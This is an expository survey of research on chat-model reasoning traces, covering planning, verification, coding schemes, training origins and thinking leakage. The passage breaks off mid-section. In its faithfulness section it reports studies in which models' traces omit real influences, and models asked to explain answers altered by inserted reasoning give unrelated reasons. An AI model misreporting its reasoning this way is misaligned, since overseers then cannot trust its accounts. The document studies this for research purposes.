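# How chat models plan before they respond, and what their reasoning traces reveal

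## What is a thinking trace, and what counts as planning?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. Many chat models now write a passage of reasoning before the response that the user reads. Researchers call this passage a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a thinking trace (trace for short). It often contains what looks like planning, such as a list of what the response must include or the order in which to work.

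People study these sentences partly because planning might improve the response, and partly because a reader could learn from a trustworthy written plan how the model arrived at its response, which is otherwise very hard to find out.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. The model cannot go back and edit a token, so any correction has to come later in the text. This is one reason traces contain so many sentences that begin with "Wait".

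A thinking model works the same way, except that it generates a trace before its response. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes this as sampling a trace z from π(· | x), where π is the model and x is the prompt, and then sampling a response y from π(· | x, z). The model therefore has the trace as input when it computes each token of the response. The trace can influence the response, though the model may make little use of it.

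The trace is ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) illustrates this with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with open weights, which anyone can download. The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then another marker that opens the "final" channel, where it writes its answer. A program reads the markers and sends the reasoning and the answer to different places. The setting for how hard gpt-oss should think is also a short line of text in its standing instructions, and training has taught the model to adjust how much it writes to match.

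*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity theory to explain why writing out intermediate steps can help a model. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of step-by-step work. A search takes a number of steps that depends on the problem, and it needs a way to stop once it has found something. When the model writes out a partial result, its next pass can start from that result. In an idealised analysis that the paper cites, a transformer (the standard network design) with t steps of writing can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t steps. The analysis shows what a model could compute by writing a trace, but not whether it uses a particular trace that way.

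The newest systems may not fit this account as well. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch story, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth to reason partly outside the tokens it writes.

### How training shapes the trace

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example outputs token by token. If the examples include traces, the model learns their wording and layout directly. Researchers call SFT a warm start when reinforcement learning follows it.

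In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs instead of copying examples, a scorer grades them, and the training update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements which of two responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a rule or a program. It might give 1 if the answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, or run tests on code. Standard RLHF has no trace, while RLVR models usually write one. A hybrid called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT) adds a trace to RLHF but still scores only the response.

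Suppose a model in training writes eight pairs of trace and response for the same prompt. The scorer grades the eight responses without looking at the traces. The update then raises the probability of the pairs that scored above the group's average, traces included, and lowers the probability of the rest. GRPO, the algorithm behind the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and behind the best models of Bhaskar and colleagues, compares outputs within a group in this way. In its simplest form, the update follows the average over samples of

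r(x, y) × ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) )

where r is the score and each ∇ term is the change in the model's parameters that would make that stretch of text more likely. (GRPO subtracts the group's average from r.) The same number multiplies both terms, and it depends on the response alone. Nothing in the formula measures whether the trace was sensible or honest. A silly detour gets a boost whenever it happens to come before a good response. Over many samples such accidents tend to cancel out, so what training reliably strengthens is whatever in the trace makes a good response more likely. A habit that makes no difference to the score can simply survive from earlier training.

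Real training recipes are more complicated than this. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for accuracy and for keeping to the required format. For R1, it added a reward against mixing languages. Format and language rewards can directly affect the trace. DeepSeek also gave R1 a warm start by training it on example reasoning, including R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had corrected. Marjanović and colleagues warn that the human-sounding patterns in R1's traces may owe a good deal to this curation.

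### A week of dinners

Here is an invented trace, much tidier than most real ones. The user has asked for seven dinners for two for under $60 and mentioned that one of the two people is allergic to sesame.

> The list has to cover seven dinners for two, cost under $60 and contain no sesame. I'll choose cheap staples first, build the meals around them, and put the total at the end. Monday is lentil soup, Tuesday is pasta with tuna, Wednesday is egg fried rice, Thursday is vegetable wraps with hummus, Friday is baked potatoes and beans, Saturday is roast chicken thighs, and Sunday is soup from the leftover chicken. Wait, hummus contains tahini, which is made from sesame. I'll use a yoghurt sauce on Thursday instead. The total is 6 + 7 + 5 + 9 + 6 + 12 + 4 = $49, which is under $60.

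The first two sentences are a written plan of what the response must contain and what the model will do. The seven meals that follow are a rough draft of the response. The draft could be confused with planning because it is a meal plan, but it is a plan for the user's week, not for writing the response.

The sentence about tahini is a check, and the yoghurt sauce is a revision that follows from it. The sum is a calculation of a number the response needs, and "That fits" is a check of that number against the budget.

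How much planning the trace contains depends on what counts as planning. A strict reader would count two sentences, while someone who counts everything before the response would count the whole passage and report that thinking models plan an enormous amount. Planning is also hard to separate from execution in real traces. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 "plans as it executes", naming a subtask and carrying it out at once without first laying out a full plan.

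One of their examples is a school problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1's trace reaches the correct total of 3 early on, then repeatedly returns to whether "half that much" could mean something else, arriving at 3 each time. The response sets out the sum in numbered steps and leaves out this rechecking.

Unlike the robe problem, the dinner request has no single right answer. A program can add up the prices and search for sesame, but there is no answer key for a good week of dinners. Bhaskar and colleagues name meal plans among the open-ended tasks to which reasoning learned through RLVR transfers poorly. The difference affects experiments as well as training. If a researcher changes a sentence in the robe trace and the answer moves from 3 to 4, the sentence clearly mattered. But changing any sentence in the dinner trace and letting the model continue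 will probably alter the list somewhat, so someone has to decide which differences count. Most causal experiments on traces therefore use questions with short, checkable answers, and it is unclear how far their results apply to open-ended chat.

### Structure, cause and report

The tahini sentence can also separate three questions that people often run together.

One question is about structure, meaning what kind of text this is. Anyone who can read the trace can answer it. The sentence tests a draft against a constraint, so it is a check.

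Finding out whether the sentence affects the response takes an experiment. A researcher could delete it, let the model continue from that point many times, and count how often hummus appears in the final list. If hummus is left out just as often without the sentence, the sentence made little difference. Perhaps the model would have caught the problem anyway when writing Thursday's entry.

Whether the sentence is a truthful report is a separate question. Suppose the user had complained about hummus earlier in the conversation, and this complaint steered the model away from it. The sentence would still be correct about tahini and look like a check, but it would give the wrong reason for the change.

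A faithful trace reflects the information and steps the model relied on to reach its answer. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. The dinner trace could be fully faithful and still be wrong. Many recipes for egg fried rice use sesame oil, and nothing in the trace deals with Wednesday.

Nwadike and colleagues also propose a simple test of faithfulness, in which researchers change a step that should matter and check whether the answer changes as predicted. If the answer doesn't change, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it. The test measures whether that step affects the answer, so a trace can pass and still leave out another influence that mattered just as much.

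A trace can change a model's answer without the model acknowledging it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted made-up snippets of reasoning into the traces of three models, across 45,000 samples. The snippets reliably changed the answers. When the researchers asked the models to explain their changed answers, more than 90% of the explanations for the most extreme snippets left out the inserted text and gave an unrelated reason. We therefore can't rely on asking a model what its trace did, though the experiment doesn't settle how truthful traces are when nobody has tampered with them.

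Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier they train to read a piece of information from the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). For example, before the model has written Monday's dinner, a probe might detect that Saturday's will be chicken. That would suggest latent planning, in which activations prepare a later part of the output without any written plan. But it wouldn't be proof, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

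### Who can read the traces

All of these methods depend on access, and researchers have good access to open-weight models. Marjanović and colleagues call R1 the first highly capable thinking model whose traces anyone could read. DeepSeek also published its weights, though not its training data. OpenAI had released o1 earlier but kept its traces hidden. OpenAI lets people read the full traces of gpt-oss, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out doing the same for the models it hosts, at least for now.

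The large commercial products return only a summary of the trace, or nothing. According to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI gives developers a summary if they ask for one and withholds the raw text, although customers pay for every token of it. Google returns summaries of Gemini's raw thoughts. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw trace, a different model writes the summaries, and many newer Claude models return no thinking text unless the developer requests it.

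Access to full thinking traces used to be wider. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google made a similar change to Gemini, which a Google product manager called "purely cosmetic". Bhaskar and colleagues wanted example traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash for a warm start but could not get the real ones, so they prompted Gemini to write simulated traces. Nobody outside Google knows how closely these resemble Gemini's real traces.

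The companies give several reasons for withholding full traces. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as a reason for limiting users of o3 and o4-mini to summaries. A later reason is to stop competitors from training models on the traces, a practice known as distillation. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes an OpenAI report in which models trained on exact traces learned more than models trained on summaries. This suggests that summaries lose something useful, which should also concern anyone who studies them.

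Someone who counts checks or changes of approach in a summary of a trace is partly measuring the habits of the summarising model, which may well drop repetitions and false starts. Causal experiments are even harder, because researchers must edit a trace and let the model continue from the edited version. Anthropic tells developers to return thinking blocks unchanged, and its system ignores any text they add to an empty one. Probes need activations, which outsiders can get only if they have the weights. Nwadike and colleagues argue that outside researchers should study written traces precisely because companies don't release weights and activations. That argument is reasonable for open-weight models and for companies that publish raw traces, but it helps little when a product hides the trace too.

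So most of the detailed evidence comes from open-weight models, often small ones. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for instance, examines the internals of 8- and 14-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek trained to reproduce the reasoning of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Current commercial models may also reason differently. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reports that OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found them increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. If that is right, experiments on R1 and its smaller relatives may overstate how much a current commercial model depends on its trace, and outsiders can't check this directly.

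## How do researchers describe and count what happens in a trace?

Researchers write rules for labelling what happens in a trace, then count the labels. Anyone who reads the dinner trace can see that the sentence about tahini is a check, but nobody can read a hundred thousand traces that way. Without written rules, two people labelling even a few dozen traces would soon disagree about what counts as a check or a plan.

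Researchers usually split a trace into units, choose a coding scheme (a list of defined categories), and have people or a language model label each unit. If several annotators label the same traces, researchers can measure how often the labels agree. They then compare how often each category appears (for example, whether correct traces contain more checks than incorrect ones) and which categories tend to follow others.

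Even splitting a trace into units takes judgement. Marjanović and colleagues found that the line breaks in DeepSeek-R1's traces don't consistently fall between thoughts. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats a sentence as one unit unless its clauses do different jobs. It would split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" before "but", because the first part gives a result and the second plans a check. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), the annotator marks the stretch of text that shows each kind of reasoning, without splitting the trace first. These stretches can overlap, so one sentence may count several times.

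### Four coding schemes

The shortest list comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, who wanted to know why one small model gained far more than another from the same reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. The scheme has four behaviours, and each could appear in an attempt at this puzzle:

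- Subgoal setting is naming an intermediate step on the way to the goal. ("First I'll try to make 8.")
- Verification is comparing a result with what the solution has to satisfy. ("8 × 4 is 32, which is the target.")
- Backtracking is abandoning an approach after finding a problem with it and trying another. ("30 × 3 is 90, which is far too high, so I'll subtract instead.")
- Backward chaining is working from the goal towards the starting point. ("32 divided by 4 is 8, so I need to get 8 from 25, 30 and 3.")

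Gandhi and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because they are easy to recognise in text, and they don't claim that the list is complete.

Marjanović and colleagues divide a trace into much larger pieces. R1 starts with a problem definition, which restates the task and often ends with something like "I need to find ...". In the next stage, the bloom cycle, R1 breaks the problem down and reaches an interim answer. It may then reconsider its earlier work in reconstruction cycles, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively". The trace ends with a final decision. The scheme has no separate planning stage because R1 mostly plans as it goes.

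The reconstruction cycles vary a lot. In one example, R1 counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them must sit together. It treats the three as a block and gets the correct answer, 720. In a later cycle it fixes one person's seat and gets 240. In another it goes back over that calculation, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. It then drops a new formula halfway through and finally tries a new approach that gives 480. A count of reconstruction cycles would treat all these cycles alike unless the annotator also recorded each one's type.

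Lee and colleagues turn a trace into a graph, with eight labels for the units and fourteen for the links between them. The main unit labels are planning, reasoning and reflection, where reflection means a comment on earlier work, such as "This seems off". The other five are fact, restatement, assumption, example and conclusion. An "execute" link joins a plan to the step that carries it out. A "verify" link joins a statement to the sentence that begins checking it, and an "attack" link joins a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. All links run from earlier units to later ones, so researchers can use them to check whether any later part of the trace used a particular step.

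Li and colleagues use 28 "elements" taken from cognitive science, in four groups: properties that reasoning should keep throughout, such as logical coherence; controls, such as managing goals and judging progress; ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by hierarchy; and operations, such as verification and backtracking. Their scheme separates decomposition from goal management, both of which Gandhi and colleagues would call subgoal setting. A child building a toy spaceship uses decomposition to divide it into body, wings and cockpit, and goal management to decide to build the wings first. The annotator scores each element 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is present.

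Some other researchers extract a search tree from the trace, and a scheme called Thought Anchors sorts sentences into eight categories.

### The dinner trace under two schemes

Here is one reasonable way to label the week of dinners under the four behaviours and under the graph scheme of Lee and colleagues.

| Part of the trace | Four behaviours | Graph scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The list has to cover seven dinners, cost under $60 and contain no sesame | None | Restatement of the request |
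| I'll choose cheap staples first, build the meals around them, and put the total at the end | Subgoal setting | Planning |
| The seven meals | None | Conclusion (an interim answer), with an "execute" link from the plan |
| Wait, hummus contains tahini, which is made from sesame | Verification | Fact |
| I'll use a yoghurt sauce on Thursday instead | Backtracking | Reasoning, with an "attack" link from the menu |
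| The total is $49, which is under $60 | Verification | Reasoning |

The trace has two verifications under the first scheme and none under the second. In the graph, a "verify" link has to lead to a planning sentence that starts a check, such as "Let me double-check", and this trace has no such sentence. In their guide, Lee and colleagues also tell annotators to label a fact as a fact even when it follows "Wait". The graph does record that the yoghurt sauce corrects Thursday's entry.

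The schemes also define backtracking differently. Gandhi and colleagues describe it both as abandoning a failing approach and as text that contradicts and replaces earlier steps. Changing one sauce fits the second description much better than the first. In the graph, a "backtrack" link joins one plan to an alternative plan, so changing the sauce doesn't count because the plan stays the same.

Neither scheme counts the opening sentence as planning, although collecting the requirements is a large part of planning a chat response. Neither has a category for a draft, so the menu is labelled either "none" or an interim answer. These gaps would matter less for the problems the researchers used. Gandhi and colleagues built their scheme around an arithmetic puzzle, and Lee and colleagues tested theirs by hand on maths, physics and chemistry questions.

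### What the counts found

Marjanović and colleagues labelled 400 R1 traces, 100 for each of four tasks: maths problems, questions with wrong or distracting context, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. R1's problem definitions were about the same length in all four tasks. The traces differed mainly in how much text R1 wrote while reconsidering its interim answer. The first cycle, called the bloom cycle, was usually the longest. Later cycles tended to get shorter, though occasionally one was long because R1 tried something new.

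To measure rumination, they calculated how much of a trace consists of repeated five-word sequences and how varied its vocabulary is. The second measure is

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

where N is the number of words in the trace and p(w) is the share of them that are the word w. H is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the trace repeats a single word throughout. On harder maths problems, repetition rose and variety fell. Neither measure can tell a useful second look from a pointless one, though, and a careful solver of a hard problem would also repeat its terms more.

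Lee and colleagues analysed 1,260 traces from three thinking models and two ordinary ones. The tasks were 30 competition maths problems, 198 science questions and 24 debatable statements, such as whether to prohibit flag burning. A trace's structure depended more on the task than on the model that wrote it. Maths traces had long runs of inference. In the debate traces, one planning sentence often led directly to another as the model listed the points it would make, much like an outline. One would expect this when a model plans an open-ended response, but the evidence comes from only 24 statements.

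They also found that most checks happen in the middle of the work. Models checked a recent step 19.1 times per trace on average and a finished answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was already valid 64% of the time and the replacement was valid 84% of the time, according to the Gemini model that judged the steps.

Of the steps judged wrong, 79.6% had no chain of links to a final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Scoring a trace by counting its errors therefore penalises many abandoned attempts that did not affect the final answer.

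Li and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with 192,212 traces. About 18,000 are curated image-reasoning examples taken from existing datasets or written with help from other models. The remaining 174,000 or so came from 17 models. For comparison, 236 people thought aloud while solving some of 30 problems, which produced 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen of the models solved the same 30 problems.

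The models showed every element that the people did, but failure was harder to see in the models' traces. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct transcripts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, on the 0-to-2 scale after a correction for length. In model traces the gap was only 0.18, so a model's failed reasoning usually reads about as smoothly as its successful reasoning. Verification differed more, averaging 0.79 in correct model traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

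The result most relevant to chat concerns ill-structured problems, which have vague goals and several defensible answers. The models' score for goal management was 0.39 lower on these than on well-structured problems, while people's was 0.09 higher. The models also did much less checking on ill-structured problems, while people did about the same amount on both kinds. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves from training on answers that a program can verify, so they check less when there is nothing to recompute. That seems plausible to me, but the comparison can't confirm it because it doesn't vary the training. The human results also rest on just ten ill-structured problems, and only 539 of the 10,597 text problems in the large collection are ill-structured.

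The order of the elements also mattered. Models most often began with forward chaining, or reasoning from the known facts towards an answer. It came first in 45% of traces on problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy. The sequence most associated with success on those problems began instead with picking out the relevant features. Li and colleagues assembled that sequence one link at a time from many traces, so any single trace may not have followed all of it.

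They then tested whether such sequences help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the successful sequence for each type of problem into written advice, which the researchers placed before the problem. The five most capable models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all problems. The researchers compared this advice with no advice, so the gains could come from having any sensible advice rather than from this particular order. Dilemmas also have no answer key, so the judge compared each response with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Advice from the same model may have made the responses more like its own without making them better.

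### How far to trust the labels

Lee and colleagues give the clearest evidence that people can apply a scheme consistently. Two annotators labelled each of 31 traces independently, and the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement was high, at 0.885 for the unit labels and 0.919 for the links, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. But the annotators had also written the paper, and both worked from the same split of each trace, so the figures don't measure disagreement about where units begin and end. The annotators disagreed most often about whether a unit was reasoning or something else. For example, one labelled a sentence about using the midpoint formula as reasoning, and the other labelled it as planning.

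The evidence for the other schemes is thinner. GPT-4o labelled the 400 R1 traces and the authors inspected its labels, but Lee and colleagues list this scheme among those that multiple human annotators have not checked. Li and colleagues had two people score a pilot set of human transcripts, then used those scores to improve the instructions for GPT-4.1, which labelled the full collection. They report a moderate agreement of 0.593 between two people and GPT-4.1, but for labelling research papers, not traces.

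A model may label traces differently from people, even when people agree closely with each other. Lee and colleagues tried several models and kept the best for each task. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best score was 0.865 for units but only 0.646 for links. When the researchers instead corrected 30 of the automatic annotations, the scores were 0.909 for units and 0.869 for links. Correcting is probably an easier test, since a reader may let a plausible label stand. The lower score for links matters for the finding about harmless mistakes, because an error can look unused if the annotating model misses a link.

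Changing the annotating model can change the counts, so verification rates from different papers can't safely be compared. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label model outputs and Qwen-2.5-32B to label training documents. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to label the traces and to judge whether the responses were correct. If GPT-4.1 is biased towards orderly text in both roles, that alone would produce some association between the labelled elements and correct responses.

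Length causes a different problem. One thinking model in the ReasoningFlow study averaged 455.6 units on a maths problem, while an ordinary model averaged 29.2 on a debate statement. The first will contain more of nearly everything. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the length of a model's trace and its total score, and corrected for it with

s′ = s × log 368 / log w

where s is the original score, w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median length. A score of 2 in a trace of 3,680 words becomes about 1.44. Another option is to calculate each element's share of the trace's total score. The choice affects the results. People and models largely agreed on which elements separate correct from incorrect traces when Li and colleagues used the corrected scores (a correlation of 0.62), but much less when they used shares (0.29).

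The size of the units researchers count can also affect their conclusions. Marjanović and colleagues looked briefly at gpt-oss on maths problems and described its reasoning pattern as very different from R1's. Lee and colleagues included both models and found that thinking models have similar structures. Both could be right if the models use a similar mix of small steps but arrange them into different large cycles. Coding the same traces under both schemes would help show whether they do.

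### When a phrase is not a check

A model can write "let me check" without checking anything. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which most checks of a finished answer only restated the answer, whether or not it was right. An annotator who goes by the wording would count each of these restatements as verification.

A count of evaluative remarks can fall even though the model is still testing candidate solutions. During training on Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another until it found the right one, without writing any such remarks.

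However, the phrases are some evidence, though imperfect, of whether a step is valid. In maths and science traces, 78.1% of the steps that a thinking model commented on positively were valid, compared with 66.2% of those it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those it commented on negatively.

Even an accurate count of real checks wouldn't show that the checks caused the right answers. Li and colleagues found that backtracking was associated with failure on algorithmic problems, where the solver follows a fixed procedure. Backtracking might cause the failures, or models might backtrack more on problems they are already getting wrong.

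The links in a graph have the same limitation, since they record how the text reads. Lee and colleagues compared their links with the influence of one step on another inside the model, which they measured by blocking the model's access to one step and recording how much its predictions for a later step changed. These influence scores predicted the links little better than a rule that picks the nearest earlier steps. A sentence can therefore seem to carry out an earlier plan even when the model relied little on that plan to write it.

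## Where do the planning patterns come from?

A model can acquire a habit, such as checking its work, in any of three stages of training: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, some of which shows people working through problems. A finished trace doesn't show which stage shaped a given sentence, so researchers have to change one stage, keep the others fixed and see what happens to the habit.

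### Two small models learn Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues used the number game Countdown to study subgoal setting, verification, backtracking and backward chaining. They trained two base models (models that have had only pretraining), Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the game with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. A correct solution earned 1 point, and keeping to the required format earned 0.1.

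Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's outputs became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only about 30%. As Qwen improved, verification and backtracking became more common in its outputs, but both stayed rare in Llama's.

Before this training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked.

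Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers next tried giving Llama the missing habits through a short warm start, which they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1,200 Countdown puzzles under instructions to use only certain behaviours, and 1,000 of its solutions became training examples. One set used all four behaviours, another used only backtracking, and three more each combined backtracking with one other behaviour. For comparison, the researchers made one set with empty traces and one with traces full of meaningless placeholder tokens. They also made a version of the four-behaviour set in which every solution was wrong.

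| What Llama imitated first | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Traces with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Much higher, in the best cases matching or passing Qwen |
| Traces with all four behaviours and only wrong solutions | The same as with correct solutions |
| Empty traces or placeholder tokens | About 30–35% |

Llama improved even after training on wrong solutions, so it can't have done so by copying correct answers. The placeholder traces show that extra length alone wasn't enough either. But every training set that helped contained backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether subgoal setting would have helped by itself.

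After priming with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining, the two that most people would call planning. Perhaps planning ahead helps little in a game where a player can quickly test one combination after another. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours, and they leave creative writing as an open question.

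They also tested pretraining. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, backtracking and verification were rare. The researchers separated documents that showed the four behaviours from those that didn't, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. Llama went on to match Qwen at Countdown after training on the first group, but improved little after training on the second. A model can therefore learn useful behaviours from text unrelated to the game, although the researchers had told the rewriting model to include those behaviours, so the text wasn't entirely natural.

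### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning creates these habits concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no example traces to imitate. Marjanović and colleagues recount that its outputs grew longer and more accurate during training, and that DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which the model began to reconsider what it had written.

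Other researchers then gave the base model, V3-Base, 500 maths questions in R1's prompt format (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). It already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

The wording and the habit can also occur separately. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one attempt to reproduce R1-Zero in which reflection appeared before reinforcement learning had changed anything. In another, the model learned elaborate self-correction without ever exclaiming. Since DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, outsiders can't trace V3-Base's "Aha" to particular texts.

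DeepSeek chose the tone of R1's reasoning through the model's warm start, which used thousands of examples of what *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process".

### How developers write planning into training data

Published stories and essays rarely come with a record of how the author planned them. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, therefore start from a finished text and construct a plan that could have led to it.

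A language model first drafts the whole plan. It then rewrites the plan one segment at a time, proposing several versions of each, and the method keeps the version that makes the finished text most predictable. The measure is perplexity (PPL), which is low when a model assigns the text a high probability. If x is the request, y the finished text and z the trace, the search looks for

z* = argmin PPL(y | x, z)

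Some of the texts were stories from a Reddit forum. Others were classic books, for which GPT-4o invented a request from the opening paragraphs. A machine also made up the plans for these books, long after their authors had finished them.

The researchers also prompted the drafting model to include phrases such as "Hmm...maybe I can..." and "Wait, that's a bit...". They discarded traces that still contained such phrases in their last tenth, because training on them could make a model deliberate forever. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepWriter, on 20,000 of the finished traces, mixed with ordinary reasoning traces for maths, code and science.

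DeepWriter often writes "let me think", "maybe", "hmm" and "wait". A version trained on traces made without the instruction to use such phrases relied on "next", "first" and "goal is to". On a writing benchmark judged by a Claude model, that version scored 62.0 in literature and arts, compared with DeepWriter's 70.6. In the other five subject areas, it scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower than DeepWriter. The developers could change the style of deliberation, and it seems to have mattered for literature and arts.

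*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards the wording during reinforcement learning. For writing tasks, part of the score counts the steps in a trace that contain a listed phrase, such as "wait" or "let me think", and also raise the probability of a reference response. An equally helpful step without a listed phrase adds nothing to this part of the score, so the number of times "wait" appears in the resulting traces would partly reflect the reward.

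Another method builds traces of trial and error out of attempts written separately. *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has a model make 64 attempts at each question and write up to four reflections on each attempt. A program keeps only the reflections that give the correct verdict on their attempt. The method then shuffles some right and wrong attempts, each with its reflection, joins them with phrases like "Let me reconsider", and puts a correct attempt at the end. The model wrote each attempt without seeing the others, although in the finished trace the second looks like a reaction to the first. The trace may even include another attempt after one that was already correct.

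These artificial retries were still useful for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested it on puzzles with four to six.

| Starting point | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| Imitation of R1's traces | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| Imitation of rearranged attempts | 2.8% | 25.1% |

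The model's checks often worked, too. On puzzles with four numbers, its reflections scored an F1 of 0.97 for identifying wrong answers and 0.65 for identifying right ones. On word puzzles, which the training didn't cover, the score for right answers fell to 0.34. Sprague and colleagues attribute this to the small model's uncertainty about which words exist.

All this makes it risky to read a trace as a record of how the text was written. One DeepWriter trace for a fantasy story contains the remark "Wait, that's a bit too straightforward", followed by ideas for plot twists. In the training examples, such remarks appeared because a prompt had asked for them, and the stories they seemed to improve were already complete. When DeepWriter answers a new request, the response doesn't exist yet, so the remark could lead to a better plot, or it may just be a phrase the model has learned to put there.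 There is some reason to expect that the trace does influence the response, because the search for low perplexity selected traces that made the text more predictable.

### Thinking leakage

A habit can also spread from one mode of a model to another. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a trace before responding, and a no-think mode, in which the software inserts an empty trace so that the model goes straight to its response. Developers often apply RLVR in no-think mode and report that the model's reasoning has improved. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, argue that much of this gain comes from the thinking mode the model already had.

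Three Qwen3 models were trained in no-think mode and tested on 90 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Because the reasoning trace was already closed, this reflection appeared in the response itself. Before this training, the same model scored 74% in thinking mode.

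To test whether the trained model had learned something new that only resembled thinking mode, Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the change made by training. They multiplied the difference between the weights before and after training, then added the result to the original weights. When they tripled the difference, 51% of responses contained the marker that ends a trace, although no trace was open. The original model had never written that marker in 1,260 no-think responses. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, just below the original model's accuracy in thinking mode.

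The researchers also found eight directions in each layer's activations that separate the two modes. While the trained model was writing, they replaced its values along those directions with the original model's values. This removed 75% of the gain from training, and the opposite swap gave the original model 50% of it. Swapping values along the eight directions in which no-think activations vary most had smaller effects, of 22% and 25%. These swaps are stronger evidence than the growing count of "wait", though they cover only the largest model and one maths competition.

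The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, which leaves the question of why training moved the models towards thinking mode. The proposed cause involves the advantage, the number by which GRPO multiplies the update for each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

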